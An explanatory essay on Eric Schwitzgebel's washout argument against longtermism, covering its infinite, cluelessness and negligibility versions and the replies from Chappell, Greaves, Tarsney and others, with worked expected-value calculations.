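# Schwitzgebel's washout argument against longtermism, and what it means for AI risk priorities

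## What is the washout argument, and what is it aimed at?

The washout argument is an objection to longtermism, the view that the expected effects of our actions on the very distant future should strongly influence what we do now. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, developed it on his blog from 2022 and then in a paper for the journal *Utilitas*. He holds that we cannot justifiably expect anything we can do now to make the world better a billion or more years from now, and that such expectations should have no weight in our decisions. He agrees with many of longtermists' practical proposals, including more caution about nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but disputes one of their reasons for them.

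Longtermists look further ahead than people who call for a long view of climate change or poverty, who usually have decades in mind, perhaps a century. The publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad for Oxford University Press, draws this contrast and presents longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is among the main moral priorities of our time.

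### The sum behind longtermism

The case for the view usually runs through expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives. In Schwitzgebel's *Against Longtermism* (2022), a blog post of 5 January 2022, the same arithmetic appears on a much larger scale. Suppose that ten billion people are alive at any time and that humanity lasts another hundred million years. Schwitzgebel multiplies the two and gets 10^18 lives. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is then worth

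10^18 × 10^-9 = 10^9,

or a billion lives. Surely, he writes, that would be worth at least a trillion dollars. If we counted only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the same one-in-a-billion chance would be worth eight lives. Nearly all of the value comes from people who do not exist yet.

The calculation is imprecise, because multiplying ten billion people by a hundred million years gives years of life rather than lives. If each person lives for a century, the total is 10^16 lives and the action is worth ten million of them. The conclusion hardly changes, because even a future a hundred times smaller would outweigh almost anything in the present.

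The longtermist argument fails under temporal discounting, which means giving less weight to a good or harm because it lies further in the future. At a discount of one per cent a year, the whole future, with ten billion people alive each year, counts for about 10^12 on Schwitzgebel's way of counting, the same as a single century at full weight. A billionth of that is a thousand lives. Longtermists therefore need a reason to reject discounting. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) prompted the post, offers one in an appendix that Schwitzgebel summarises. If the discount follows anything other than an exponential curve, a bookmaker can sell the discounter a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If it is exponential, one death 6,000 years from now matters far more than a billion deaths 9,000 years from now. At one per cent a year, the single death would count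 roughly ten thousand times as much.

Schwitzgebel built the sum himself. He describes it as broadly in Ord's spirit and notes that Ord prefers vaguer and more cautious language. Ord argues that humanity is passing through a short period of unusual danger. In his view, we will either ruin ourselves in the next few centuries or reach "existential security", where the risk of self-destruction stays very low and humanity could have a vast future. If so, work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) protects everything that might come later.

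### From four objections to one paper

*Against Longtermism* contains four objections to this. Schwitzgebel doubted that the danger would ever pass, since more powerful technology gives each later century more ways to destroy itself. He doubted that we can tell which present actions would help a society a million years away. He thought it reasonable to care much more about the near future than the distant future. And he worried that thinking about remote consequences becomes an excuse to neglect the people around us. Fellow philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied to all four the next day in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) and judged them interesting but "ultimately unpersuasive".

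In the comments under Schwitzgebel's post, a reader pointed out that even a one per cent chance of lasting safety would leave the longtermist with an enormous expected value. Schwitzgebel allowed that one per cent might be reasonable, mainly because humanity could spread among stars too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. He conceded that the objection from continuing danger could not work alone in that case, but the objection from ignorance still could if our uncertainty about the far future is radical enough.

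Schwitzgebel returned to the subject on 23 August 2022, the week after the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. Schwitzgebel's post, *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2022), gave the argument its name. It presented a new infinite version and two finite versions, one recommending scepticism about which actions are good for the far future and the other based on how small the chance of affecting it is. A post of 20 December 2023, also titled *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023), announced a full essay and used the names that the versions have kept: the Infinite Washout Argument, the Cluelessness Argument and the Negligibility Argument. On 6 June 2024 Schwitzgebel (2024) presented the essay at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had issued Greaves and MacAskill's defence of longtermism as a working paper.

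Schwitzgebel had dropped one of the original four objections by then. In January 2022 he had appealed to Confucian ethics, in which a person ought to care most for close family, then for more distant relatives, then for neighbours, and so on. He argued that he could care intensely about his children, somewhat about their possible grandchildren, and only dimly about descendants a thousand generations on. Ord's two objections to discounting don't apply to this view, because it is based on concern for particular people and societies, not a preference for earlier dates. None of the later versions relies on it. Other philosophers still defend similar views. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. Leaving the Confucian objection out made Schwitzgebel's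 argument harder to dismiss. A longtermist who thinks that all lives count equally, whenever they occur, can dismiss that objection as a disagreement about values, but can't dismiss a claim about what we are able to know in the same way.

The 27 December draft of *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) keeps the fourth objection in a smaller role. It lists neglect of people who are already suffering among the possible downsides of thinking on a billion-year scale.

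The accepted manuscript of *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) is dated 31 July 2025. *Writings of 2025* (2026), Schwitzgebel's New Year retrospective, lists it as "forthcoming in Utilitas" and describes it as a commentary on MacAskill's book. Schwitzgebel's publication list for 2026 has the same entry. The finished text is online, but EconPapers' contents pages for *Utilitas*, which run to volume 38, issue 2 (June 2026), do not include it. As of that issue, the paper had no volume or page numbers.

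### A narrower target

Schwitzgebel also changed his target between the draft and the paper. In the draft, longtermism is the view that expectations about the long-term future, up to a billion years and beyond, should "substantially" influence our decisions. The *Utilitas* paper argues against billion-year-plus longtermism, the view that our decisions should be influenced by their expected effects a billion or more years ahead.

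The change narrows the target by excluding effects in the first billion years. It also widens it by dropping the word "substantially", so that anyone who gives the billion-year future even slight weight now counts as an opponent. Dropping the word fixed a mismatch in the draft, which concluded that expectations about that future should have no influence at all but targeted only the view that they should have a substantial one.

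Schwitzgebel admits that MacAskill does not explicitly commit himself to billion-year-plus longtermism and that other prominent longtermists do not explicitly defend it. He gives two reasons for attacking it anyway. First, longtermists assume it whenever they estimate the total number of future lives, as both Ord and MacAskill do. Second, it follows from ordinary expected value theory on two modest assumptions: that we care what happens after the first billion years, and that something we can do now has a non-zero chance of making that period better.

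The second reason seems right. The theory sets no date at which to stop counting, so a longtermist who refuses all discounting has no obvious place to stop. But a longtermist who did accept a cutoff at a billion years would keep a very large future. The sum in *Against Longtermism* covers only a hundred million years, a tenth of the time after which the paper's thesis applies, and it already comes to a billion lives. MacAskill's book has an even shorter horizon in its subtitle, which RePEc, an index of economics journals, lists as *A Million-Year View* for the London edition. For his argument to cover these shorter periods, Schwitzgebel also needs to claim that justified expectations end well before a billion years. He believes they end sometime after the first thousand years, but he does not say when.

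### The thesis and its three versions

Schwitzgebel's thesis is that, for any action we could take now, we are never justified in believing it will have a "non-negligible positive influence" on the world a billion or more years from now. The claim is about justified belief, so present actions could still have huge effects at that distance, including good ones. It is also limited to actions actually available to us. Schwitzgebel concedes that if we could obliterate the Earth today, it would be reasonable to think that doing so would probably make the billion-year future much worse.

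The thesis rules out only non-negligible expectations about the future beyond a billion years. A negligible expectation could still break a tie between two options that are equally good until then, if one looks very slightly better afterwards. Schwitzgebel therefore adds a separate argument that thinking on this scale takes effort and invites overconfidence, and he expects these drawbacks to outweigh the minute benefit of getting the answer right. This argument moves his conclusion from giving the billion-year future almost no weight to giving it none.

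The three versions form a sequence of concessions:

- The Infinite Washout Argument denies that we can add up an action's effects at all, because any chance of infinitely many good and bad effects leaves its expected value undefined.
- The Cluelessness Argument grants the longtermist a finite sum, for instance by ending the count at the heat death of the universe, and denies that we can justifiably guess which present actions would increase it.
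- The Negligibility Argument grants that we can guess which actions would help, and denies that the chance of a benefit lasting so long is large enough to matter.

Schwitzgebel needs only one of the three versions to succeed, so a longtermist who wants the billion-year future to count has to answer all of them. He presents the infinite version as an objection in principle, which holds whatever our circumstances, as long as we assign some probability to a universe in which our actions have endless effects. The two finite versions depend on facts about our situation, so they show at most that we, as we are, should not be longtermists. Creatures with better foresight or more durable influence might not be subject to them.

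This difference is relevant to Wilkinson's worry, in *How to neglect the long term*, about critics who reject longtermism on grounds that would hold even if the future were more populous or we had better opportunities to help it. He suggests that such arguments may commit these critics to implications they would not want. The infinite version is more vulnerable to this objection than the finite versions, which largely avoid it because different facts would change their conclusions.

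### What "washout" means

Schwitzgebel took the word "washout" partly from Greaves and MacAskill, who discuss "washing out" as a possible objection to their own view. They mean that the expected difference between two actions fades over time, quickly enough for the near-term effects to dominate. That meaning fits Schwitzgebel's Negligibility Argument but not the rest of his paper. In a note to the 2023 draft, he explains that his "washout" is broader and covers both what Greaves and MacAskill call washing out and what they call cluelessness. It also covers two of the factors by which Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, limits the range of decisions that longtermism governs, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney's "epistemic challenge" to longtermists.

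In this broad sense, washout is the loss of any justified, non-negligible expectation of far-future benefit from a present action. The effects need not fade. In the infinite version they multiply without end, and in the cluelessness version they may be enormous, but we cannot tell whether they are good. This difference came up under the December 2023 post, when Duncan Webb, who had published a formal model of the "washing out hypothesis", asked how the new argument related to it. Schwitzgebel answered that he could accept the model as a first pass for the finite case, despite a general distrust of formal models over such long periods. For the infinite case he wanted a model that allowed for both good and bad effects without limit, where the total is negative infinity plus positive infinity, which is undefined.

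The broad meaning also clarifies a sentence in *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future*, a popular version Schwitzgebel wrote for the online magazine The Latecomer. He recommends there that we discount the well-being of anyone alive in a billion years "all the way to zero". He specifies that the discount is on epistemic grounds, so he is advising people to leave far-distant events out of present decisions because of what we cannot know. In the *Utilitas* paper, he writes that he is not denying the value of those events.

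In *Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel still favours giving priority to reducing existential risk, "including for very low risks". He thinks a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction deserves to be taken seriously, and a one-in-a-hundred chance should be a major focus of the whole world's attention. His reasons concern people now alive and the generations that follow them.

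## Can we add up an action's far-future effects, or tell whether they are good?

### Sums with no answer

The infinite version of the argument starts from physics. Schwitzgebel, who worked out the details with the philosopher of physics Jacob Barandes, asks what happens if you raise your hand. Particles take slightly different paths and disturb other particles, and these disturbances continue past the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. In standard models, time continues forever after that, so chance fluctuations will eventually produce brains, planets and whole galaxies, and your raised hand will have helped to determine which. For example, a stray photon in one galaxy gives a diplomat cancer, which leads to a war, while a stray photon in another leads an astronomer to a prize. On this picture, almost every act has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad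 ones.

Now compare two uses of a million dollars. One is a gift to an effective charity, with ordinary benefit m. The other is burning down the house of a neighbour with an annoying dog, with ordinary "benefit" n. The totals are

charity: m + ∞ − ∞

arson: n + ∞ − ∞

and neither is a number. It doesn't help to assume that good wins in the long run, because m + ∞ and n + ∞ are equal. Doubting the physics doesn't help either. With a credence (a degree of belief) of only 0.1% in this cosmology, the gift is worth 0.999m + 0.001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined.

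Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, propose a repair called Sum of Value-Probability Differences. It compares the two acts location by location, where a location is a person or a point in space and time. For each location, we multiply each possible level of value by how much the choice changes its probability, then add up the results. We have no evidence that charity makes any particular event after heat death more likely than arson does, so those locations contribute zero, and charity comes out better on the finite sum that remains.

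Schwitzgebel has two doubts. First, some locations may have infinite or undefined expected value, and subtracting one such quantity from another need not give zero. Second, some choices, such as sending a light signal towards galactic north instead of south, may change what we should expect at one location after another without end. Tarsney and Wilkinson admit a further gap. If our descendants might create new universes or run infinitely many computations, then anything that affects humanity's survival also has predictable effects on infinitely many locations. If some of those locations would be good and others bad, the principle can fail to rank the options in the kind of choice longtermists care about most.

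The larger problem with the infinite version is that it may prove too much, since even a charitable gift made only for the sake of people alive today has effects that never end. Schwitzgebel knows this. In August 2022 he called the argument a reductio ad absurdum of judging actions by all their consequences with no temporal discounting, and wrote that it obviously doesn't follow that we may murder people for fun. But then everyone who cares about consequences needs some way to exclude the endless effects, and a longtermist can do so by counting only those before heat death, which still leaves trillions of years. The infinite version seems to defeat the simplest undiscounted sum, but it gives no reason to prefer a horizon of a thousand years to one of a trillion.

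### Why stop at heat death?

A longtermist could stop counting at heat death, because whatever our acts cause afterwards is unpredictable chance. Schwitzgebel thinks this is reasonable but has drawbacks. The longtermist no longer treats all times alike, and ignores a tiny chance that our descendants find some way to outlast heat death. More importantly, the reason for stopping is that we can't predict what our acts will cause after that point, and we may be unable to predict it long before then. The last stars in the observable universe will burn for many trillions of years, so a billion years from now is close to the start of the period the longtermist wants to count.

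The longtermist can reply that although nothing we know connects a present choice to any particular event after heat death, we can be fairly sure that if humans die out this century, there will be no humans in a billion years. To make the cutoff earlier, Schwitzgebel has to argue that even here we can't tell which outcome is better. He offers two outrageous arguments, one in favour of human extinction and one in favour of nuclear war. He endorses neither conclusion, but uses the arguments to make the point that such stories are easy to invent and put numbers on, and that we have no good way to evaluate them. He compares his aim to that of Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic who set arguments of equal weight against each other so that people would suspend judgement.

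### The Dolphin Argument

The first begins with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. The most obvious solution, which Schwitzgebel finds depressing, is that technological civilisations tend to destroy themselves quickly. Suppose we will almost inevitably do so within 10,000 years. A violent end would probably wipe out many other species, but a peaceful one, in which people stopped having children, would leave the planet in decent condition for dolphins, whose lives seem well worth living.

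He then assigns values. A year of Earth with humans and other thriving species is worth X. A year with the other species but no humans is worth X/100, and a year on a planet that we have wrecked is worth X/200. Over a billion years this gives

self-destruction after 10,000 years: 10^4 × X + 10^9 × X/200 ≈ 5 × 10^6 X

peaceful exit now: 10^9 × X/100 = 10^7 X

so leaving now is about twice as good.

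This depends heavily on the near-certainty of self-destruction. If humanity lasted the whole billion years, the total would be 10^9 X, a hundred times the value of leaving. Call the chance of that p. Staying is then worth about p × 10^9 X + (1 − p) × 5 × 10^6 X, which passes 10^7 X once p is above roughly 0.5%. If the one per cent chance of lasting safety that Schwitzgebel conceded in January 2022 meant a one per cent chance of lasting a billion years, staying would be worth about 1.5 × 10^7 X and the argument would fail. (He was uneasy about the concession, and wrote in the comments on *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* that he might withdraw it.)

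Schwitzgebel therefore adds a possible benefit of our leaving. A better species might evolve, perhaps from dolphins or bonobos, that cares more for play, art and love than for technology and conquest. It might also be more likely than we are to last. If its years were also worth X, and we ignore the time it would need to evolve, staying would be better only if our chance of lasting exceeded its chance by about half a percentage point. His point is that nobody knows how to estimate either chance that precisely.

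Readers of his December 2023 post challenged both halves of the argument. Alex Popescu suggested that life may be so improbable that we can explain the silent sky without supposing that civilizations destroy themselves. Schwitzgebel answered that life's early start on Earth is weak evidence against this, but agreed that the probability is hard to judge. Another reader objected that humans might settle 100,000 planets while contented bonobo-like successors stayed on one. Schwitzgebel replied that settlers could ruin more durable life wherever they went, and that even a 0.01% chance of this per century in each star system would be too much, because over ten million centuries it becomes nearly certain. He conceded that this reply works only if complex life is fairly common, say in one star system in a hundred. If most of the galaxy is empty, settlers would have far less to destroy, and the case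 for human survival is much stronger.

### The Nuclear Catastrophe Argument

Longtermists want humanity to take existential risk seriously, and they generally think that a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone. Schwitzgebel combines the two claims. Suppose a war now has a 5% chance of ending humanity but frightens the survivors into greater caution for 10,000 years, which lowers existential risk from 2% to 1.9% per century. The chances of surviving those hundred centuries are

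without a war: 0.98^100 ≈ 13.3%

with a war: 0.95 × 0.981^100 ≈ 14.0%

so war comes out slightly ahead. Waiting would be worse, because weapons will improve. If the chance of surviving a war fell to 75% in a century's time, we would have missed the best moment.

Small changes to these numbers reverse the result. The war lowers the chance that people will exist after 10,000 years if the chance of surviving it is below about 90%. It also lowers that chance if survival stays at 95% but the lesson reduces the risk only to 1.95% per century, half the reduction that Schwitzgebel assumes. The calculation considers only whether people exist after 10,000 years, not how they live or what they can still achieve.

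Schwitzgebel might welcome this fragility, since he holds that longtermist sums are equally fragile. But he also says we lack the means to evaluate such arguments, and checking how much a result depends on its assumptions is one such means. The argument for war requires a high chance of survival, a lesson that people remember for 10,000 years, and no lasting damage large enough to offset the lesson's benefit. We can reasonably think that combination unlikely without knowing anything about the year one billion. The Dolphin Argument holds up better, because we have almost no evidence about its key quantities.

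### Three ways to model ignorance

Schwitzgebel does not conclude from these arguments that extinction or nuclear war is *almost* as likely to be good as bad in the long run, because that would be enough to make the longtermist's case. If the chance of a bad result were 50.1% and the chance of a good one 49.9%, with a trillion lives at stake either way, the expected loss would be 0.2% of a trillion, or two billion lives. In August 2022 he had considered a bolder estimate, a 60% chance that peace in 2023 would be better than nuclear war in 2023 for the whole history of the planet. He granted that longtermists could use that figure, but denied that we are entitled to even that much confidence.

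Schwitzgebel offers three ways to model an ignorance this deep. The first is exact cancellation. If we assume that a war would make the world either better or worse by some amount x over a billion years, our credence in "better" should be exactly 50%, whatever x is. The second, which he tentatively prefers, is a default rule. If we expect an action to do some amount of good y in the short to medium term, we should treat its expected billion-year effect as y too, so later effects add nothing. In the final version of the paper, he lets sufficiently good evidence override this default but says we have none in these cases. The third is to conclude that mathematical decision theory is the wrong tool here and "more likely to mislead than enlighten".

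Refuting exact cancellation therefore doesn't refute the Cluelessness Argument. As early as January 2022, in his comments on *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, Schwitzgebel admitted that exact symmetry is hard to argue for with anything as complicated as the future of humanity. He defined radical ignorance there as ignorance that makes it reasonable to give a topic no weight in a decision, however large the stakes. Whether the number of stars is odd or even is a clear case, because the two possibilities are symmetrical.

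### Are greater capacities good by default?

Richard Yetter Chappell thinks we know too much to be this uncertain about far-future effects. In the main text of *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, he called it far-fetched to hope that a rebuilt civilisation would learn from a nuclear war. People who had just lived through a pandemic were not investing seriously in preventing the next one, so he saw little reason to expect better from people whose disaster was in the distant past. He also thought civilisation might never fully rebuild.

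In the comments, Chappell said that robust liberal institutions, economic growth, basic research and moral progress tend to improve humanity's course, while existential risks and severe environmental damage tend to worsen it. He granted that surprises are possible, but compared treating them as being as likely as the expected effects to refusing to save a drowning child because the child might grow up to be the next Hitler.

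Schwitzgebel answered that the bad possibilities he cites are unsurprising. Growth gives states and individuals more power to carry out unwise plans, research makes self-destruction easier, and liberal electorates may not choose leaders who are extremely cautious about existential risk. He also mentioned the idea that global warming might prevent a worse ice age tens of thousands of years from now. Chappell classed this with the child-Hitler case, because a humanity that survived that long would have much better ways to manage its climate.

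They then narrowed the dispute to whether short-term and long-term benefits usually coincide. Schwitzgebel saw no reason to assume so, since drinking a third beer or spending retirement savings early is pleasant now and harmful later. Chappell pointed out that both examples reduce a person's wealth or abilities, whereas saving and improving lives increases humanity's general capacities, including its capacity to solve problems. In his view, greater capacities are good by default, and it needs a special explanation if they turn out to be harmful.

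In his last substantive reply, Schwitzgebel argued that we plausibly face more existential risk than people did in the seventeenth century because of our greater technological capacities. Chappell agreed that certain technologies create new risks, but counted these as the special explanations he had in mind. He thought we should assess each technology separately and perhaps slow some research down. He saw no reason to think that global health and development in general would be counterproductive, and he thought the default defeated any claim of total cluelessness.

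Neither Schwitzgebel nor Chappell quite settles the matter. Schwitzgebel's comparison is damaging because the danger that longtermists emphasise comes from the growth of human power in general, so it is odd to treat that danger as an exception. But if greater capacities are even slightly more likely to help than to harm over the whole future, Chappell has the 50.1% that Schwitzgebel concedes would be enough. Schwitzgebel has given good reasons to doubt the default, but to rebut the longtermist he must also show that we aren't justified in thinking either help or harm more likely.

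### Does survival keep our options open?

In a comment on the August 2022 post, Drake Thomas defended preventing extinction without forecasting what a good future would contain. He argued that survival leaves our options open and gives us time to work out what we value, and that we can act on what we learn only if we survive. Even if human existence is bad for the world in ways that would take 10,000 years to understand, the harm done in that time would be small compared with the loss of 10^100 years that we might otherwise have wanted.

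Schwitzgebel accepted Thomas's other main claim, that we have some information about how to make extinction less likely. He called the point about time correct but incomplete, because our extra centuries might deprive a better species of its own time to reflect, or of the chance to exist at all. The longer we take to go extinct, the more likely we are to have already wiped out the animals that could have replaced us.

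This answer is weaker than it looks because, although both losses are irreversible, humans are better able to correct a mistake. If people came to believe that dolphins or bonobos had better prospects than humans, they could protect them or even make way for them, whereas dolphins could not bring humans back. Thomas's argument fails only if we are likely to do the damage before we learn better. Schwitzgebel thinks this is likely, since he expects us to go extinct within a few hundred or a few thousand years. But that is a forecast about the next few millennia, and he allows that we can make some estimates on that scale.

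### When suspending judgement is warranted

Greaves's *Cluelessness* offers a way to judge the dispute, by distinguishing simple from complex cluelessness. In her example of the simple kind, you help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, changing which children they conceive and so the rest of history. The actual effects almost certainly won't cancel out. If each effect were an independent step of equal size, up or down, a million of them would typically leave you about 800 steps from where you started. But for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so the *expected* effects cancel and you can ignore them.

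Cluelessness is complex when we have some reasons to think that one act will have systematically better unforeseen effects than another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is distributing bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children may increase the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, and Greaves denies that any plausible principle requires equal credences whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

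In a note to the 2023 draft, Schwitzgebel accepts Greaves's treatment of simple cases, at least where the effects are finite, and suggests that his own dolphin and nuclear examples may be complex. That seems right, but it means he can't claim that the possible good and bad effects cancel exactly. The claim that war would teach us caution has no equally plausible counterpart pointing the other way, so our credences don't have to be 50%.

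What remains depends on how a rational person should respond to complex cases, and Greaves considers two answers. On the first, we settle on a credence as best we can and act on it. She allows that this may be correct, and if it is, Chappell's slight lean is enough for the longtermist. On the second, we are rationally required to hold a set of probability functions, because the evidence does not favour any one of them. Human survival might then have a higher expected value than extinction on some functions and a lower one on others, and we could not say whether it is better or worse for the far future. That would be a respectable form of suspended judgement, close to Schwitzgebel's third model, but it would also need some way to stop the same uncertainty from paralysing near-term choices. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails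 and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, gives more ordinary reasons for doubt than the dolphin example. Cutting nuclear stockpiles can weaken a country's ability to retaliate and so make a first strike more attractive. Research on enhanced pathogens, meant to guard against pandemics, can cause a laboratory outbreak. Friederich argues that such complications are typical of work on existential risk, and that side effects are easier to investigate for a bednet charity, which has a record to study. These examples give us reason to doubt that we know which measures reduce the risk of extinction. The Cluelessness Argument also requires a separate point, that we don't know whether extinction would be bad for the billion-year future.

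We might also distrust our own inclination to think that an action will help or harm the far future. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* claims that beliefs about what helps the far future rest on judgement calls that the evidence neither supports nor undermines, and that evolution never selected for getting them right. Evolution didn't select for skill at quantum physics either, but physicists can test their guesses, while nobody can test a guess about an action's effects in a billion years.

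Some of Schwitzgebel's audience at the Global Priorities Institute accepted most of this but thought that, even after allowing for overconfidence and lack of imagination, we might find one action modestly better for the far future and could reasonably act on that. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), written the following week, Schwitzgebel describes their advice as playing the game carefully and his own as not playing. He compares far-future forecasts to a horoscope that someone consults after weighing the ordinary evidence. The horoscope either agrees with the evidence and changes nothing, or disagrees and leads to a worse choice. He then allows that a forecast may have a tiny evidential value. If it predicts a gain of trillions of lives and we discount that by 24 orders of magnitude, we are left with about a trillionth of a life. That is too little to change almost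 any real decision, yet people who have done the forecasting will be tempted to give it more weight.

The warning about temptation is sound, but the discount of 24 orders of magnitude is an assumption. A discount of nine orders of magnitude would leave thousands of lives. Suspending judgement seems too strong a response to Schwitzgebel's nuclear example, because we know something about wars and how people recover from them. It is easier to defend when the question is whether faster technological growth is good for the far future, or whether our descendants would do better than whatever might replace us.

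## How quickly does the chance of a lasting benefit shrink?

In the Negligibility Argument, Schwitzgebel grants that preventing human extinction would be good for the far future and asks how much difference any one action is likely to make after the first billion years.

### Two ways to value a donation

His example is a $100,000 donation to a longtermist fund, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of adding a trillion happy people after the first billion years, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of adding ten trillion, and so on. Each step is worth one life in expectation. If the number of extra people can't exceed 10^16, there are five steps, so the donation is worth five lives. If the limit is 10^50, it is worth 39 lives, which might make it a good use of the money.

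Now imagine that the chance of a trillion extra people is one in ten quadrillion (10^-16), and that each tenfold increase in their number makes the outcome twenty times less likely instead of ten. The donation is then worth

1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + … = 2/10,000

of a life, and the donor should probably buy mosquito nets. Schwitzgebel has changed two things here. The lower starting probability accounts for most of the difference, since it would reduce 39 lives to 0.0039 by itself. The faster decline matters because it keeps the total small however many people the future could hold.

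Schwitzgebel defends the smaller probabilities by comparing them with voting. In a simple election with ten million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly one in ten million. A one-in-a-trillion chance of adding a trillion lives after a billion years is only five orders of magnitude smaller, and he thinks that estimate is far too high. Before a trillion descendants can exist, at least 999 billion other people must live, each with their own plans and closer to that distant future than we are.

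The comparison works less well for extinction than for other kinds of influence. Later generations can undo our reforms, but if we die out, there will be no later generations to correct the mistake. If we survive, a later generation could still die out, which would make our survival irrelevant to the billion-year future.

Schwitzgebel's next step covers this possibility. For a donation to matter in a billion years, a chain of events has to connect the two, and each event must both depend on the donation and be necessary for the final benefit. The chain breaks if humanity dies out later anyway, or if it would have survived without the donation. If the chance of a break is 50% per century, the chance that the chain lasts ten million centuries is

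0.5^10,000,000 < 10^-3,000,000

and no physically possible number of future people could make up for that.

### The generous case

Longtermists reply that the danger may not last, so Schwitzgebel considers a case that he regards as generous to them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that, if we survive the next 10,000 years, we nearly eliminate existential risk and make good values permanent. After that, the chance of extinction, or of anything else that cancels our good intentions, is only 1% per million years. The chance that the benefit lasts a billion years is

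0.01 × 0.99^1000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^-7

or about four in ten million. We must then multiply this by the small chance that a present action decides whether humanity survives the first 10,000 years. Schwitzgebel concludes that no action could realistically have a one-in-a-trillion chance of adding a trillion lives after a billion years.

That may be true, but it doesn't show that the expected benefit is negligible, because a civilisation that had lasted a billion years could have far more than a trillion people still to come. At a risk of 1% per million years, it would last another hundred million years on average. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living for a century, that is 10^16 lives, which multiplied by 4.3 × 10^-7 gives about four billion. An action that prevented extinction today would also save the eight billion people now alive. On these figures, counting the billion-year future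 increases the benefit by at most about half, so ignoring it would do little harm.

The result is very different if humanity spreads to other stars. If 10^30 lives lie beyond the first billion years, multiplying by four in ten million still leaves about 4 × 10^23 lives. An action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would then be worth hundreds of billions of lives. It would be worth less than one life only if that chance were below about 2 × 10^-24.

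Schwitzgebel also considers a more pessimistic case, in which the benefit lasts only if a thousand one-in-ten chances all turn out well, about one every million years. The probability of that is 10^-1000, which is so small that even 10^50 future lives could not compensate. This case differs from the generous one mainly in the chance that the benefit survives each million years, which is 10% instead of 99%. Over a billion years, that difference reduces the probability that the benefit lasts by about 995 orders of magnitude.

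Someone unsure which rate is right, with 99% credence in the pessimistic one and 1% in the optimistic one, should again put the chance of lasting a billion years at 4.3 × 10^-7, because nearly all of that chance comes from the optimistic rate. To bring the overall chance down to 10^-1000, Schwitzgebel would need a credence of about 10^-996 in the optimistic rate. He says he is committed only to the claim that the odds are tiny and shrink rapidly as the imagined benefit grows, not to particular odds. He thinks this plausible enough to accept unless someone gives a rigorous argument against it. But tiny odds support his conclusion only if our credence also falls faster than the stakes rise.

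### Is our era uniquely dangerous?

The optimistic rate is credible only if the danger falls sharply in the future. At a constant risk of one in a hundred per century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 2 × 10^-44. *Against Longtermism* gives several reasons to doubt that the danger will fall so far. Greater cooperation might not help, because people who relied on one technological system to live or reproduce could all die if it failed. In the extreme case, humanity could merge into a single planet-sized organism, and the species would go extinct if that organism died. Cooperative societies also attract free riders. A selfish group might prosper for a long time from a technology with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of destroying everyone, and stopping such groups could require force, which has its own risks.

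In the comments, Drake Thomas argued that our century must be unusual, since economic growth can't continue at its present rate until the year 10,000. Schwitzgebel agreed about growth, but replied that the longtermist case requires our time to be unusual in its existential risk, and that he had never seen a good argument for that.

He conceded to other readers that these doubts can't settle the matter alone if lasting safety has even a small chance. In a later comment he wavered, and compared long survival to the St Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles with each lucky coin toss. He suggested that the odds of repeated luck might eventually become small enough to outweigh the size of the win. In the standard game they don't, because each further toss halves the chance and doubles the prize. Every possible run therefore adds the same amount to the expected value, which is infinite. His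 suggestion works only if the chance falls faster than the prize grows, which is the point in dispute.

### A model with numbers

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, based on an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that saving a life costs $3,000. The other is to fund pandemic research, which might help humanity survive the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for those thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving them would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14.

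The benefit then fades at a rate r, the yearly chance of an event that makes our earlier survival irrelevant. Such an event could be a later catastrophe or the rise of another civilisation that would have taken our place anyway. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(-rt).

If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion healthy years of life annually, each further year of survival adds

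6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^-14 = 1.2 × 10^-4

healthy years to the value of the research. It takes about 83 million years to match the public health programmes, so the research does more good only if r is below about one in 83 million per year. Tarsney ends this count after 500 million years, when a hotter Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable, so no value remains beyond the first billion.

The threshold is much easier to meet if people begin settling other stars in a thousand years, travel at a tenth of the speed of light and number 300 million at each star. Value then grows roughly with the cube of time, and the research is worth more than the public health programmes if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. At a rate of one in a hundred per century, which Schwitzgebel mentioned in January 2022, the research is worth about three times as much as the programmes.

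This partly supports Schwitzgebel, because very little of that value lies a billion years away. At the threshold, 99% of it arrives within about 75,000 years. Tarsney thinks we have some reason to be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

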